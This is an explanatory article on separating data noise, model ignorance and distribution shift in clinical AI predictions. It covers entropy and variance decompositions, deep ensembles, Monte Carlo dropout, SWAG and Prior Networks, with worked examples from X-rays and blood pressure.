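# Separating data noise, model ignorance and distribution shift in clinical AI predictions

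## What are data noise, model ignorance and distribution shift?

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of a medical event from information about a patient. The input may be a set of values from the patient's record (age, blood pressure, laboratory results), an image, or a signal such as an electrocardiogram. The event may already be present, such as cancer in an ovarian tumour, or may occur later. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease, early death in heart surgery patients and deterioration in people in hospital with COVID. Some of these models are regression equations with half a dozen terms, and others are neural networks with millions of parameters.

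A 20% risk of heart disease describes a group: about 20 in every 100 patients with the same inputs to the model would develop the disease. Unlike blood pressure, risk in this sense is not a property of the patient, because every patient belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency of disease. A 60-year-old woman who smokes and has a sister with heart disease belongs to the group of 60-year-old women, the group of smokers, and the much smaller group of people who match her on all of these characteristics. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) uses it to explain why two valid models with different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks.

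The probability also doesn't show how far to trust it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares the question of whether a flipped coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili would answer 50% to both, but a dictionary settles the question about the word, while nothing settles the question about the coin before it lands. A model's 50% can reflect either kind of uncertainty. In medicine, it can also come from a patient unlike anyone in the model's training data. *Total predictive uncertainty* is all the uncertainty in a model's prediction for one case, whatever its source.

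### One X-ray model, three reasons for doubt

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and returns the probability of a particular lung disease, and it returns 0.5 for three different patients.

One patient moved during the exposure, and the blurred image does not show the marks that would distinguish diseased from healthy lung. Even an ideal model given only this image would stay near 0.5. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, or data noise, which remains even for the best possible model using the same inputs. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, mention sensor noise and motion noise as typical causes. The term also covers outcomes that have not happened yet. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and as Barreñada and colleagues point out, that does not invalidate the prediction.

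Another patient's image is sharp, but the disease was rare in the training data, with perhaps a few dozen cases among many thousands of films. A model trained on a slightly different selection of those films might have returned 0.2, or 0.8. This uncertainty about which model is right is called *epistemic uncertainty*, or model ignorance, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace it to two causes. The developers may have picked a type of model that cannot express the true relation between image and disease, or they may have had too few cases to identify the best model of a suitable type. More cases help only with the second problem.

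The last patient's X-ray comes from a new scanner, which renders soft tissue with a contrast that no training image had, so the patterns the model learned may not apply. This is *distributional uncertainty*, which arises because the case comes from a different distribution than the training data. The difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is a *distribution shift*. *UQMIA* (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard classification networks produce scores for every input, familiar or not. The 0.5 is therefore partly luck. The same model could just as easily have returned 0.98 for this image, and the radiologist could not have told from the score that the image was unfamiliar to the model.

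Real cases often combine these problems. For example, if the developers removed all blurred films before training, a blurred film is both noisy and unlike the training data.

### Why the source matters

A clinician can retake the blurred X-ray or order a different test, such as a CT scan. Adding more X-rays to the training set would not make this one clearer. Aleatoric uncertainty is "irreducible", as many authors call it, only while the inputs stay the same. Kendall and Gal note on the conference poster for their paper that better sensor precision can remove it. CREATIS-MYRIAD, a medical imaging research group, explains in a 2026 tutorial that the clinician can run other tests to clear up the ambiguity, and the developer can give the model other kinds of information. Sometimes no further test exists, because the event has not happened yet and nothing measurable today determines it. Clinician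 and patient then have to plan around the risk as it stands, which Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, describe as risk management that accepts biological variability.

With the sharp image, it is better to ask a specialist who has seen the disease before and to collect more cases for the next version of the model. Retaking the image would not help, because the second film would look like the first. Hekler and Buettner recommend consulting an expert, collecting more data or not automating the decision. According to CREATIS-MYRIAD, a case with high epistemic uncertainty is also a good candidate for the training set, because it comes from the area where the model can improve most.

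The problem with the new scanner affects every patient scanned on it, so it calls for a broader response. A cautious hospital would stop using the model on those patients until someone has compared its predictions with confirmed diagnoses. Barreñada and colleagues advise local validation and updating for such differences. If the model fails the check, its developers need training images from the new scanner, a remedy that Malinin and Gales (2018) also propose in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*.

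Most clinical AI systems make none of these distinctions. According to Hekler and Buettner, they merge aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into a single confidence score. Some imaging tools, for example, colour low-confidence regions of a scan so that the physician will examine them more carefully. The colour often marks gaps in the training data rather than ambiguity in the patient's case, so the physician can mistake a weakness of the model for a medically difficult area.

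Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when a prediction has to be made at once, with no option to decline or wait. Separating the kinds of uncertainty helps only when someone can postpone the decision, hand it over or obtain more information, which medicine usually allows. Even then, some responses are the same whatever the cause. Gheiji and colleagues list a second read, additional imaging and confirmatory testing as responses to an uncertain prediction in general, and total predictive uncertainty would be enough to trigger those. The reason to separate the kinds is that other choices depend on the cause, such as whether to retake the image, retrain the model or withdraw it from a scanner.

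### Typical sources in three types of data

The table below gives examples similar to the X-ray one from other kinds of clinical data. It draws mainly on the list of sources of uncertainty in Barreñada and colleagues and on a survey by Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*.

| Type of data | Aleatoric (data noise) | Epistemic (model ignorance) | Distributional |
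|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular records | Miscoded diagnoses; missing values; inaccurate self-reports | Few patients with the outcome; doubt about which predictors or type of model to use | New hospital; different laboratory assay kit; change in referral or treatment over time |
| Medical images | Blur, low contrast or artifacts; disagreement among radiologists | Rare disease; few labelled examples of a finding | New scanner or acquisition settings; different patient population |
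| Physiological time series | Loose sensor; patient movement; sampling too slow to catch brief events | Few recordings of a rare heart rhythm | New device; different sampling rate; use at home of a model built on hospital data |

Several entries, such as disagreement among radiologists, could go in another column. CREATIS-MYRIAD counts ambiguous labels as aleatoric, reasoning that they limit any model that learns from them. Barreñada and colleagues put disagreement between raters under epistemic uncertainty, along with other differences in how people measure things, and propose standardising definitions and procedures. Both placements are defensible because any panel of experts would disagree about some films, but other disagreements would disappear if the radiologists first agreed on what counts as a nodule.

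Missing values are similar. A missing blood result is a gap in one patient's record, and a clinician can often fill it by ordering the test. But physicians decide whom to test, and Barreñada and colleagues note that these decisions vary between hospitals and even between individual doctors. If a model has learned to use the absence of a test to make predictions at one hospital, the pattern of missing tests may be different at the next, and the missing values then become part of a distribution shift.

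Sampling a time series at a higher rate captures finer detail, but Lechuga López and colleagues warn that the model may then start fitting the noise. A lower rate can miss short-term patterns.

### AUROC, calibration and unfamiliar cases

Researchers judge prediction models mainly by how well they rank patients and by whether their probabilities come true.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC can also be used to evaluate an uncertainty score. It is then the chance that the score is higher for a randomly chosen wrong prediction than for a randomly chosen right one, or higher for an unfamiliar case than for a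 familiar one.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of an event, about 200 of them will have it. For a model that names a diagnosis, Gheiji and colleagues say that predictions with a probability of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time.

A model can be well calibrated but rank patients badly, or the reverse. A model that gave every patient the population's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every probability from a good model would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged. Both measures describe groups of patients, and Barreñada and colleagues stress that calibration does not measure how uncertain the estimate for one individual is.

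Both figures hold only for patients like those in the test data. A case that resembles the training data is *in-distribution*, and a case unlike it is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. A child's X-ray is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on X-rays of adults. The model may still predict correctly, since some of what it learned about adult lungs may apply to children, but its record on adults is poor evidence that it will.

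A distribution shift does not always produce out-of-distribution (OOD) cases. Populations can differ in how common a disease is, how doctors treat it and how strongly a predictor is associated with the outcome. If a hospital sees the same sorts of patients as the one that supplied the training data, but the disease is half as common among them, the model's probabilities will tend to be too high. A check that looks for unusual inputs one patient at a time will miss this kind of shift, because each patient resembles those in the training data.

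### Where the terms come from

The technical terms for data noise and model ignorance are older than clinical AI. "Aleatory", the form that engineers prefer, comes from the Latin word for dice, and "epistemic" comes from the Greek word for knowledge. Engineers who estimate earthquake hazards have used the two concepts widely since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses* (Liou and Abrahamson, 2023). They have to allow for both randomness in the earthquakes and the existence of several credible models of the same region. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), which was guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, made treating the two separately a basic part of its method.

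A US National Research Council panel reviewed that guidance and questioned it in the chapter *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press). An analyst can treat a region's earthquakes as random events or model individual faults whose position and stress are poorly known. The total uncertainty is about the same, but far more of it is epistemic in the model with faults. The panel concluded that the classification was ambiguous unless all uncertainty is regarded as lack of knowledge. It also questioned whether decisions need the classification, since a rational bettor should stake the same amount on a coin before the flip, when the uncertainty is aleatory, as on a coin that has landed out of sight, when it is epistemic.

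Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, proposed the pragmatic rule that an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory if not. Liou and Abrahamson accept that the classification depends on the model, but hold that the ambiguity disappears once the analyst has chosen a model.

Aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the inputs in clinical models. Suppose the developers of the X-ray model add a blood test as a second input. Patients whose images look alike may have quite different blood results, and some of the aleatoric uncertainty then goes away. The definition of aleatoric uncertainty therefore has to include the words "using the same inputs". Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding inputs also increases epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more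 data.

Machine learning researchers adopted the terms aleatoric uncertainty (data noise) and epistemic uncertainty (model ignorance) during the 2010s. In a survey published in a journal in 2021, Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite 2014 work that applied the distinction to medical decision making, and they credit Kendall and Gal with advocating it in deep learning in 2017. In 2018, Malinin and Gales named distributional uncertainty as a third kind. Others, including CREATIS-MYRIAD and Barreñada and colleagues, classify distribution shift as epistemic uncertainty, and researchers still disagree about whether there are two kinds or three.

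## How does a model measure data noise and its own ignorance?

A single network returns one probability for each patient, and a probability of 0.5 could reflect either data noise or model ignorance. The standard way to tell them apart is to compare several models that fit the training data about equally well. If they all return the same uncertain probability for a patient, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric (data noise), while any disagreement between them counts as epistemic (model ignorance). In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) gave two ways to quantify this, one using entropy and the other variance. Researchers mostly use entropy when the outcome is a category, such as a diagnosis, and variance when it is a quantity, such as blood pressure.

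### Splitting a probability with entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5. It changes slowly near the peak, falling by only 0.12 bits as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but by 0.41 bits as p rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

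The split takes four steps:

1. Run the patient's data through M models and average the M probabilities.
2. Take the entropy of that average. This is the total predictive uncertainty.
3. Take the entropy of each model's own probability, and average these M entropies. This is the aleatoric part.
4. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The remainder is the epistemic part, and its technical name is mutual information.

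*Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baur, Samek and Ma, 2025) applies these formulas to chest X-rays. The table below applies them to two invented patients. Five models predict each patient's risk, and the predictions average 0.5 for both patients.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the five models | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
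| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total (entropy of the average) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of each model's probability | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.47, 0.88, 1, 0.88, 0.47 |
| Aleatoric (average of the entropies) | 1 bit | 0.74 bits |
| Epistemic (difference) | 0 bits | 0.26 bits |

A clinician who saw only the average or only the total could not tell these patients apart. The split suggests ordering another test for patient A, and getting a specialist's opinion and collecting more training cases for patient B.

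Patient B's uncertainty still comes out as mostly aleatoric, even though the models range from 0.1 to 0.9, because most of the five probabilities are far from 0 and 1. The epistemic part would reach 1 bit only if half of the models returned 0 and the other half returned 1. Two models that return 0.4 and 0.6 have an epistemic score of just 0.03 bits, although a treatment threshold could easily lie between them. A low score therefore does not prove that the models agree closely enough for a clinical decision.

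Mutual information also measures how much learning a patient's outcome would reduce, on average, the uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose the five models are equally credible, at 20% each, and patient B turns out to have the disease. Bayes' rule then gives them credibilities of 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36%. The uncertainty about which model is right falls from 2.32 to 2.06 bits, and this drop of 0.26 bits equals patient B's epistemic score. Patient A's outcome would not change the credibilities, because all five models made the same prediction.

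Depeweg and colleagues used this property to choose which data to collect next. They worked with artificial problems, so they knew where the noise was and where data were scarce. In one, they drew 750 points from a curve whose noise varied along its length. The epistemic score was highest where there were few points, but the total score did not identify those areas. They then used the scores to select new data over 150 rounds. Selecting by the epistemic score led to clearly better predictions than selecting by the total score on two of the three problems, and to similar predictions on the third.

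### Splitting a quantity with variance

When the outcome is a number, each model can return a mean (its best estimate) and a variance (the spread it expects around that estimate). The law of total variance then provides the split:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

The average of the predicted variances measures data noise (aleatoric uncertainty), and the variance of the predicted means measures the model's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, recommend this split for photoplethysmography, the light-based pulse recording made by smartwatches and fingertip oxygen sensors.

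Suppose five networks estimate a patient's systolic blood pressure from such a recording. Their means are 118, 121, 120, 123 and 118 mmHg, which average 120, and their predicted variances average 100. The means differ from 120 by −2, 1, 0, 3 and −2, and the squares of these differences average 3.6. The epistemic variance is therefore 3.6, the aleatoric variance is 100 and the total is 103.6.

Variances are in squared units, so their square roots are easier to interpret. The standard deviation is 10 mmHg for the aleatoric part, 1.9 mmHg for the epistemic part and about 10.2 mmHg in total. The two parts do not sum to the total because only variances add. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% range runs from about 100 to 140 mmHg. Training more networks or collecting data from more patients could narrow that range only slightly, while a cleaner recording might narrow it much more.

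Variance also works for yes/no outcomes. An outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so patients A and B both have a total variance of 0.25. All of patient A's variance is aleatoric, while patient B's is 0.17 aleatoric and 0.08 epistemic. Patient B's epistemic share is therefore 32%, compared with 26% using entropy. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that the variance and entropy splits are both cases of one general law, with different measures of spread. The two measures rank A and B the same way, but a threshold set for one can't be reused for the other.

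Entropy can also be calculated for continuous quantities, where it can be negative and is harder to estimate. But it reflects the whole shape of each prediction. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that the variance split uses only means and variances. Suppose one model predicts a pressure close to 120, and another predicts either 110 or 130 with equal probability. Both means are 120, so the epistemic variance is zero even though the predictions differ. Mutual information would reflect the difference. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), mutual information and epistemic variance roughly match when every model's prediction is close to a bell curve and the curves have about the same width.

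### How a network learns its own noise level

The predicted variance of 100 in the blood pressure example needs an explanation, because no training record lists the right amount of noise. The network learns it from its own errors. Its final layer has two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For a patient whose measured pressure is y, that loss is, apart from a constant,

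½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

If a prediction is wrong by 10 mmHg, the loss is 3.61 with a predicted variance of 25, 2.80 with a variance of 100, and 3.12 with a variance of 400. The loss is lowest at 100, the square of the error. A new patient's error is not available in advance, so the network minimizes its overall loss by predicting the average squared error among patients with similar inputs. If recordings with a loose sensor tend to produce large errors, the network learns to predict a large variance for them.

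Both terms are necessary. Kendall and Gal explain that without the logarithm, the network could reduce its loss to zero by predicting infinite variance for everyone. They also point out that because the loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, noisy examples and wrong labels have less influence on training. This improved performance by 1 to 3% in their experiments on street scenes and depth estimation. They have the network predict the logarithm of the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

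A model learns the variance from the errors of its own predictions, so the variance is only as good as those predictions. If the developers fit a straight line to a curved relation, the variance will include the errors from the poor fit, and model ignorance will look like noise. The opposite happens when a network memorises its training data. Its errors on that data are tiny, so it predicts too little noise for new patients. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) mention the risk of this kind of overfitting in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*.

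Many developers instead train on squared error, and a network trained that way outputs no variance. Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, trained blood pressure models with both losses. For the squared-error models, the only uncertainty estimate available before any later correction was the disagreement among predictions. Disagreement alone can badly understate the uncertainty. In the example above, it would give a standard deviation of 1.9 mmHg instead of 10.2.

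Classification networks do not need a second output to represent noise, because a probability of 0.5 already does so. The usual training loss rewards probabilities that match the observed frequencies. Kendall and Gal still added a noise output to classifiers. Their network predicts a mean and a variance for each class's raw score, draws random scores from that distribution, converts each draw into probabilities, and averages these probabilities across draws.

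### Estimating noise from altered images and several annotators

Test-time augmentation estimates data noise by running several slightly altered copies of an input through the same model. An X-ray might be shifted a few pixels, rotated by two degrees or made brighter, none of which should affect the diagnosis. If the predicted probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies, it depends on details that could easily have been different in another exposure. The method needs no retraining and works with a single model. However, a poorly trained model may also be unstable under small changes, so the spread doesn't measure data noise alone. Lechuga López and colleagues list the method mainly as a way to improve calibration after training.

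Labels from several annotators give a more direct estimate. Suppose five radiologists read a film and three of them see a nodule. A majority vote records the label as "nodule", just as it would if all five had agreed. If the developers keep the proportion and train the model to predict 0.6, the model can learn which kinds of film readers disagree on. A target of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, compared with zero for a unanimous label. Lechuga López and colleagues describe work on lung nodules in which the regions of model uncertainty were related to the places where radiologists had drawn different outlines.

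Having several specialists read each case takes a lot of their time, and five readers give only a rough estimate of the proportion who would choose each label. A model trained on these labels will also treat disagreement as noise even when clearer definitions would have removed it.

### Where the several models come from

In principle, Bayes' rule supplies the models needed to measure epistemic uncertainty. The developer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the network's weights. Updating the prior on the training data produces a posterior, which gives more probability to settings that explain the data well. Each setting is a model, and the prediction is an average over all of them, weighted by the posterior. With unlimited data, the posterior would narrow to a single setting and epistemic uncertainty would vanish.

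Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference replaces each weight with a bell curve, which doubles the number of values to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples possible settings of the weights, drawing more often from the plausible ones. It comes closer to the true posterior but takes a lot of computation. The choice of method also affects how uncertainty is divided between data noise and model ignorance. Depeweg and colleagues found that one of their approximations divided it much as a high-quality Monte Carlo method did, while others, including standard variational inference, did not.

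A *deep ensemble* uses several networks instead of a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train them on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different random order, and recommend five networks by default. Five networks need five times the training computation, memory and storage of one, although they can train in parallel. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but add that their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

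*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one trained network, which saves training time. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The switching normally stops after training, but Monte Carlo dropout continues it during prediction, and the developer runs each patient's data through the network many times. Each pass switches off a different selection of units, so the answers vary slightly. Prediction takes longer as a result, with 50 passes taking about 50 times as long as one.

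The spread of the answers depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. At a rate of zero there is no spread, however little the model has learned. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues question whether dropout approximates a Bayesian posterior, because a posterior has to depend on the training data and an untuned dropout rate does not. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share most of their weights.

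*SWAG* (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also uses one training run. Towards the end of training, the weights keep moving around a good solution. SWAG records this movement, fits a bell-shaped distribution to it and draws new sets of weights from that distribution, with each set defining a model. The table summarises the trade-offs, mostly as Gillis and Trappenberg describe them.

| Method | Source of the models | Main cost | Main weakness |
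|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Draws from a bell curve for each weight | Twice as many values to learn; slower training | Usually covers one type of solution |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Samples from the posterior | Very heavy computation | Sensitive to settings; impractical for most large networks |
| Deep ensemble | Separate training runs | Five times the training and storage for five networks | Expensive for large models |
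| Monte Carlo dropout | Random units off at each pass | Many passes per patient | Spread depends on the dropout rate; copies are similar |
| SWAG | Draws from the end of one training run | One training run, then a pass for each draw | Copies are similar |

### Why separately trained networks differ more

Training is like walking downhill in a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the error on the training data. A large network's landscape has many valleys with almost equally low floors, and the weights in each valley explain the same data in a different way. Separate training runs start in different places and end in different valleys. Dropout and SWAG vary the weights within one valley.

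Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this explanation on sets of everyday photographs. They trained networks from different random starts and made altered copies of each trained network by four methods, including dropout and a bell-curve method similar to SWAG. They counted how often two networks put the same photograph in different classes. The copies mostly classified photographs the same way as the network they came from, even when their weights had moved a long way. The separately trained networks disagreed far more. The comparison accounted for accuracy, because less accurate networks disagree more through random mistakes alone. The gap was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

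Copies from one run therefore tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, because they show how much the prediction varies within one explanation of the data and leave out the other explanations that fit equally well. Combining SWAG runs from several separately trained networks makes up much of the shortfall, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, but that again requires the extra computation of an ensemble.

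The networks have to diverge early in training to end up in different valleys. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes earlier work in which runs that shared the first part of their training ended up in the same valley, even when they saw the remaining data in different orders. This may matter for medical imaging, where developers often start from a network already trained on everyday photographs, as Baur and colleagues did. Five networks that start from the same pretrained weights could vary less than five trained from scratch.

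Another way to make networks differ is the bootstrap, which gives each one a random sample of the training patients, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains about 63% of the patients, some of them more than once. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse, because neural networks benefit from more data. Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*. They compared four ways of training five-member ensembles, using data from 2,039 people, and found that the bootstrap increased the variety of the networks' internal representations about twice as much as different starting weights alone.

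The two findings concern different goals, because Lakshminarayanan and colleagues judged the quality of the predictions, while Hariharan and colleagues chose the method that gave the most variety. More disagreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy, since a developer can always increase disagreement by training worse models. One clear argument for the bootstrap is that it imitates the effect of recruiting different patients, which varying the starting weights does not do.

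### What the arithmetic assumes

All of these calculations assume that the models cover the plausible explanations of the data. The formulas measure disagreement only among the included models. Patient A's epistemic score of zero means that the five models agree, but they could all be making the same mistake.

If a developer adds five models of another type, and all of them give patient A a risk of 0.2, the average risk falls to 0.35. Although nothing about the patient has changed, total uncertainty falls to 0.93 bits, the aleatoric part falls to 0.86 bits and the epistemic part rises from 0 to 0.07 bits. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the type of model is hard to quantify, and that common practice is to fix the type and consider only the uncertainty in its weights. Most ensembles therefore cover too few designs. They also cover too few patients, because every member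 has the same training set.

Networks trained on the same data can make the same errors. If the sickest patients at one hospital usually had their X-rays taken with a portable machine, five networks may all learn to associate the look of portable images with disease. They would then agree in wrongly predicting disease for a healthy patient whose X-ray came from that machine, and the measured epistemic uncertainty would be low. Training more networks on the same X-rays would not reveal the problem.

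Bayesian averaging relies on a stricter version of the assumption, that one of the models under consideration is the true one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that ensembles can do better when none of the models is true, because an ensemble combines its members instead of searching for the single best one. They add that even exact Bayesian averaging offers no guarantee when the model is used on patients who differ from those in the training data.

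The split into data noise and model ignorance has no separate term for patients unlike those in the training data. Training makes the models agree on familiar cases but does little to constrain their predictions on other patients. Those predictions often differ from model to model, which raises the epistemic score, but the models can also agree on a wrong answer. Some methods therefore try to measure unfamiliarity directly, either by using a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over probabilities) or by measuring the distance between a patient and the training cases.

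## How does a model detect a patient unlike its training data?

Suppose the five models from the earlier examples all predict a risk of 0.98 for patient C, who is unlike anyone in their training data. Total predictive uncertainty is then only 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for patients A and B. Because the models agree, the epistemic (model ignorance) score is zero and all 0.14 bits count as aleatoric (data noise). By these measures, patient C's prediction looks the safest of the three.

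Such agreement can come from how networks extrapolate. Many networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces, and beyond the training data they continue the last piece. Suppose the log-odds of disease, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by 1 for every 10 units of a blood marker, and the highest value in the training data was 100, where the risk was 80%. A network that continues the line predicts a 98% risk at a value of 125.

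Five networks trained on the same patients may all extrapolate in the same way, because nothing forces them to disagree about unfamiliar patients. Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* that nothing pulls the networks' average prediction back towards the overall frequency of the outcome. To detect that patient C is unlike the training data, a hospital needs a measure of how familiar the inputs are, which the five probabilities don't provide.

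### Which shifts show up in the inputs?

Statisticians distinguish three types of distribution shift by what changes between the training data and the patients the model meets in use.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The risk for given inputs | A hospital starts admitting older patients |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | How patients with and without the outcome look | An epidemic makes pneumonia more common |
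| Concept shift | The risk for given inputs | The mix of inputs | A new treatment saves patients who would have died |

Covariate shift is the easiest to detect, because some of the new patients may have inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Label shift is harder to detect because each X-ray still resembles the training data. Suppose a finding appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. If 20% of patients have the disease, 24% of all X-rays show the finding, and 67% of patients with the finding have the disease. If the disease becomes half as common, 17% of X-rays show the finding, and only 47% of those patients have the disease. A model that still predicts a 67% risk for them overestimates it by 20 percentage points. The shift is detectable only from the drop from 24% to 17% in the share of X-rays that show the finding.

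No detector that uses only inputs can find a pure concept shift, where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs do not. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain kind of record used to die, and a new treatment reduces this to 10%. If the records look the same as before, any score calculated from them will also be the same. To find the shift, the hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes, which can take years for a ten-year risk. In practice, a new treatment often leaves traces in the inputs, such as an unfamiliar drug in the medication list, and a detector may pick those up.

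### Prior Networks

An ensemble gives a handful of probabilities for each patient. The Prior Networks of Malinin and Gales instead use one network to produce a whole distribution over the possible probabilities. Their framework adds a layer to the usual Bayesian average:

P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

Here x is the patient's data, D the training data, θ the network's weights, μ the probabilities of the possible diagnoses and y the diagnosis itself. The formula describes a draw in three steps:

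1. Draw a set of weights θ that fits the training data. The spread at this step is epistemic uncertainty (model ignorance).
2. Draw the probabilities μ from the distribution that those weights give for this patient. The spread at this step is distributional uncertainty.
3. Draw a diagnosis y using those probabilities. The spread at this step is aleatoric uncertainty (data noise).

In an ordinary ensemble, each set of weights gives exactly one set of probabilities, so the second step has no spread.

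Malinin and Gales chose a Dirichlet distribution over μ, with one positive parameter for each diagnosis. With two possible diagnoses, disease and no disease, a Dirichlet of (α₁, α₂) gives an average probability of disease of α₁/(α₁ + α₂). The sum α₁ + α₂, called the precision, determines how tightly the probabilities cluster around that average. Both (50, 50) and (1, 1) have an average of 0.5, but (50, 50) has a narrow peak there, while (1, 1) makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely.

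Ordinary training can't set the precision because it depends only on the average, and multiplying both numbers by ten leaves the average unchanged. Malinin and Gales therefore trained the network on two sets of data. For each familiar case, the target was a sharp Dirichlet concentrated on the correct diagnosis, and for each out-of-distribution (OOD) case, it was the flat Dirichlet. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. After successful training, a blurred X-ray of a familiar type should produce a sharp peak at 0.5, and an X-ray from an unknown scanner should produce a flat distribution.

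One test used everyday photographs as the familiar cases and pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. The Prior Network separated them with an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network and 0.906 for Monte Carlo dropout.

The weakness of training a network on out-of-distribution (OOD) cases is that developers have to choose those cases. They can generate artificial ones at the edge of the training data or take them from another dataset. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) objects that suitable data are often unavailable and that a case can differ from the training data in endless ways. A network that has learned to give flat outputs for children's X-rays may still give a sharp one for an adult X-rayed on a new scanner.

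### Splitting the uncertainty three ways

The extra layer makes it possible to split the total entropy into three parts. The derivation uses the chain rule of information, which adds up the reductions in uncertainty as facts become known one at a time. All quantities below are for one patient and a fixed training set.

1. The total predictive uncertainty is H(y), the entropy of the average prediction.
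2. Knowing the correct weights would reduce it, on average, to H(y | θ). The reduction is the mutual information I(y; θ), which measures model ignorance.
3. Knowing the probabilities μ as well would reduce it further, to H(y | μ, θ). This reduction is I(y; μ | θ), the distributional part.
4. Once μ is known, the weights give no more information about the outcome. What remains is H(y | μ), the expected entropy given the probabilities, which is data noise.

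Adding the pieces together gives

H(y) = H(y | μ) + I(y; μ | θ) + I(y; θ)

or total = data + distributional + model.

For a single network with fixed weights, the model term is zero. Ulmer and colleagues give an exact formula for the data term. With two diagnoses and whole numbers a and b in the Dirichlet, it reduces to

h(a + b) − a/(a + b) × h(a) − b/(a + b) × h(b)

where h(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The result is in natural units, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. For (1, 1), the formula gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, or 0.72 bits. The total is 1 bit, so the distributional part is 0.28 bits.

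| Dirichlet output | Average probability | Total | Data | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (98, 2): familiar and clear | 0.98 | 0.14 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.007 bits |
| (50, 50): familiar but noisy | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| (1, 1): unfamiliar | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

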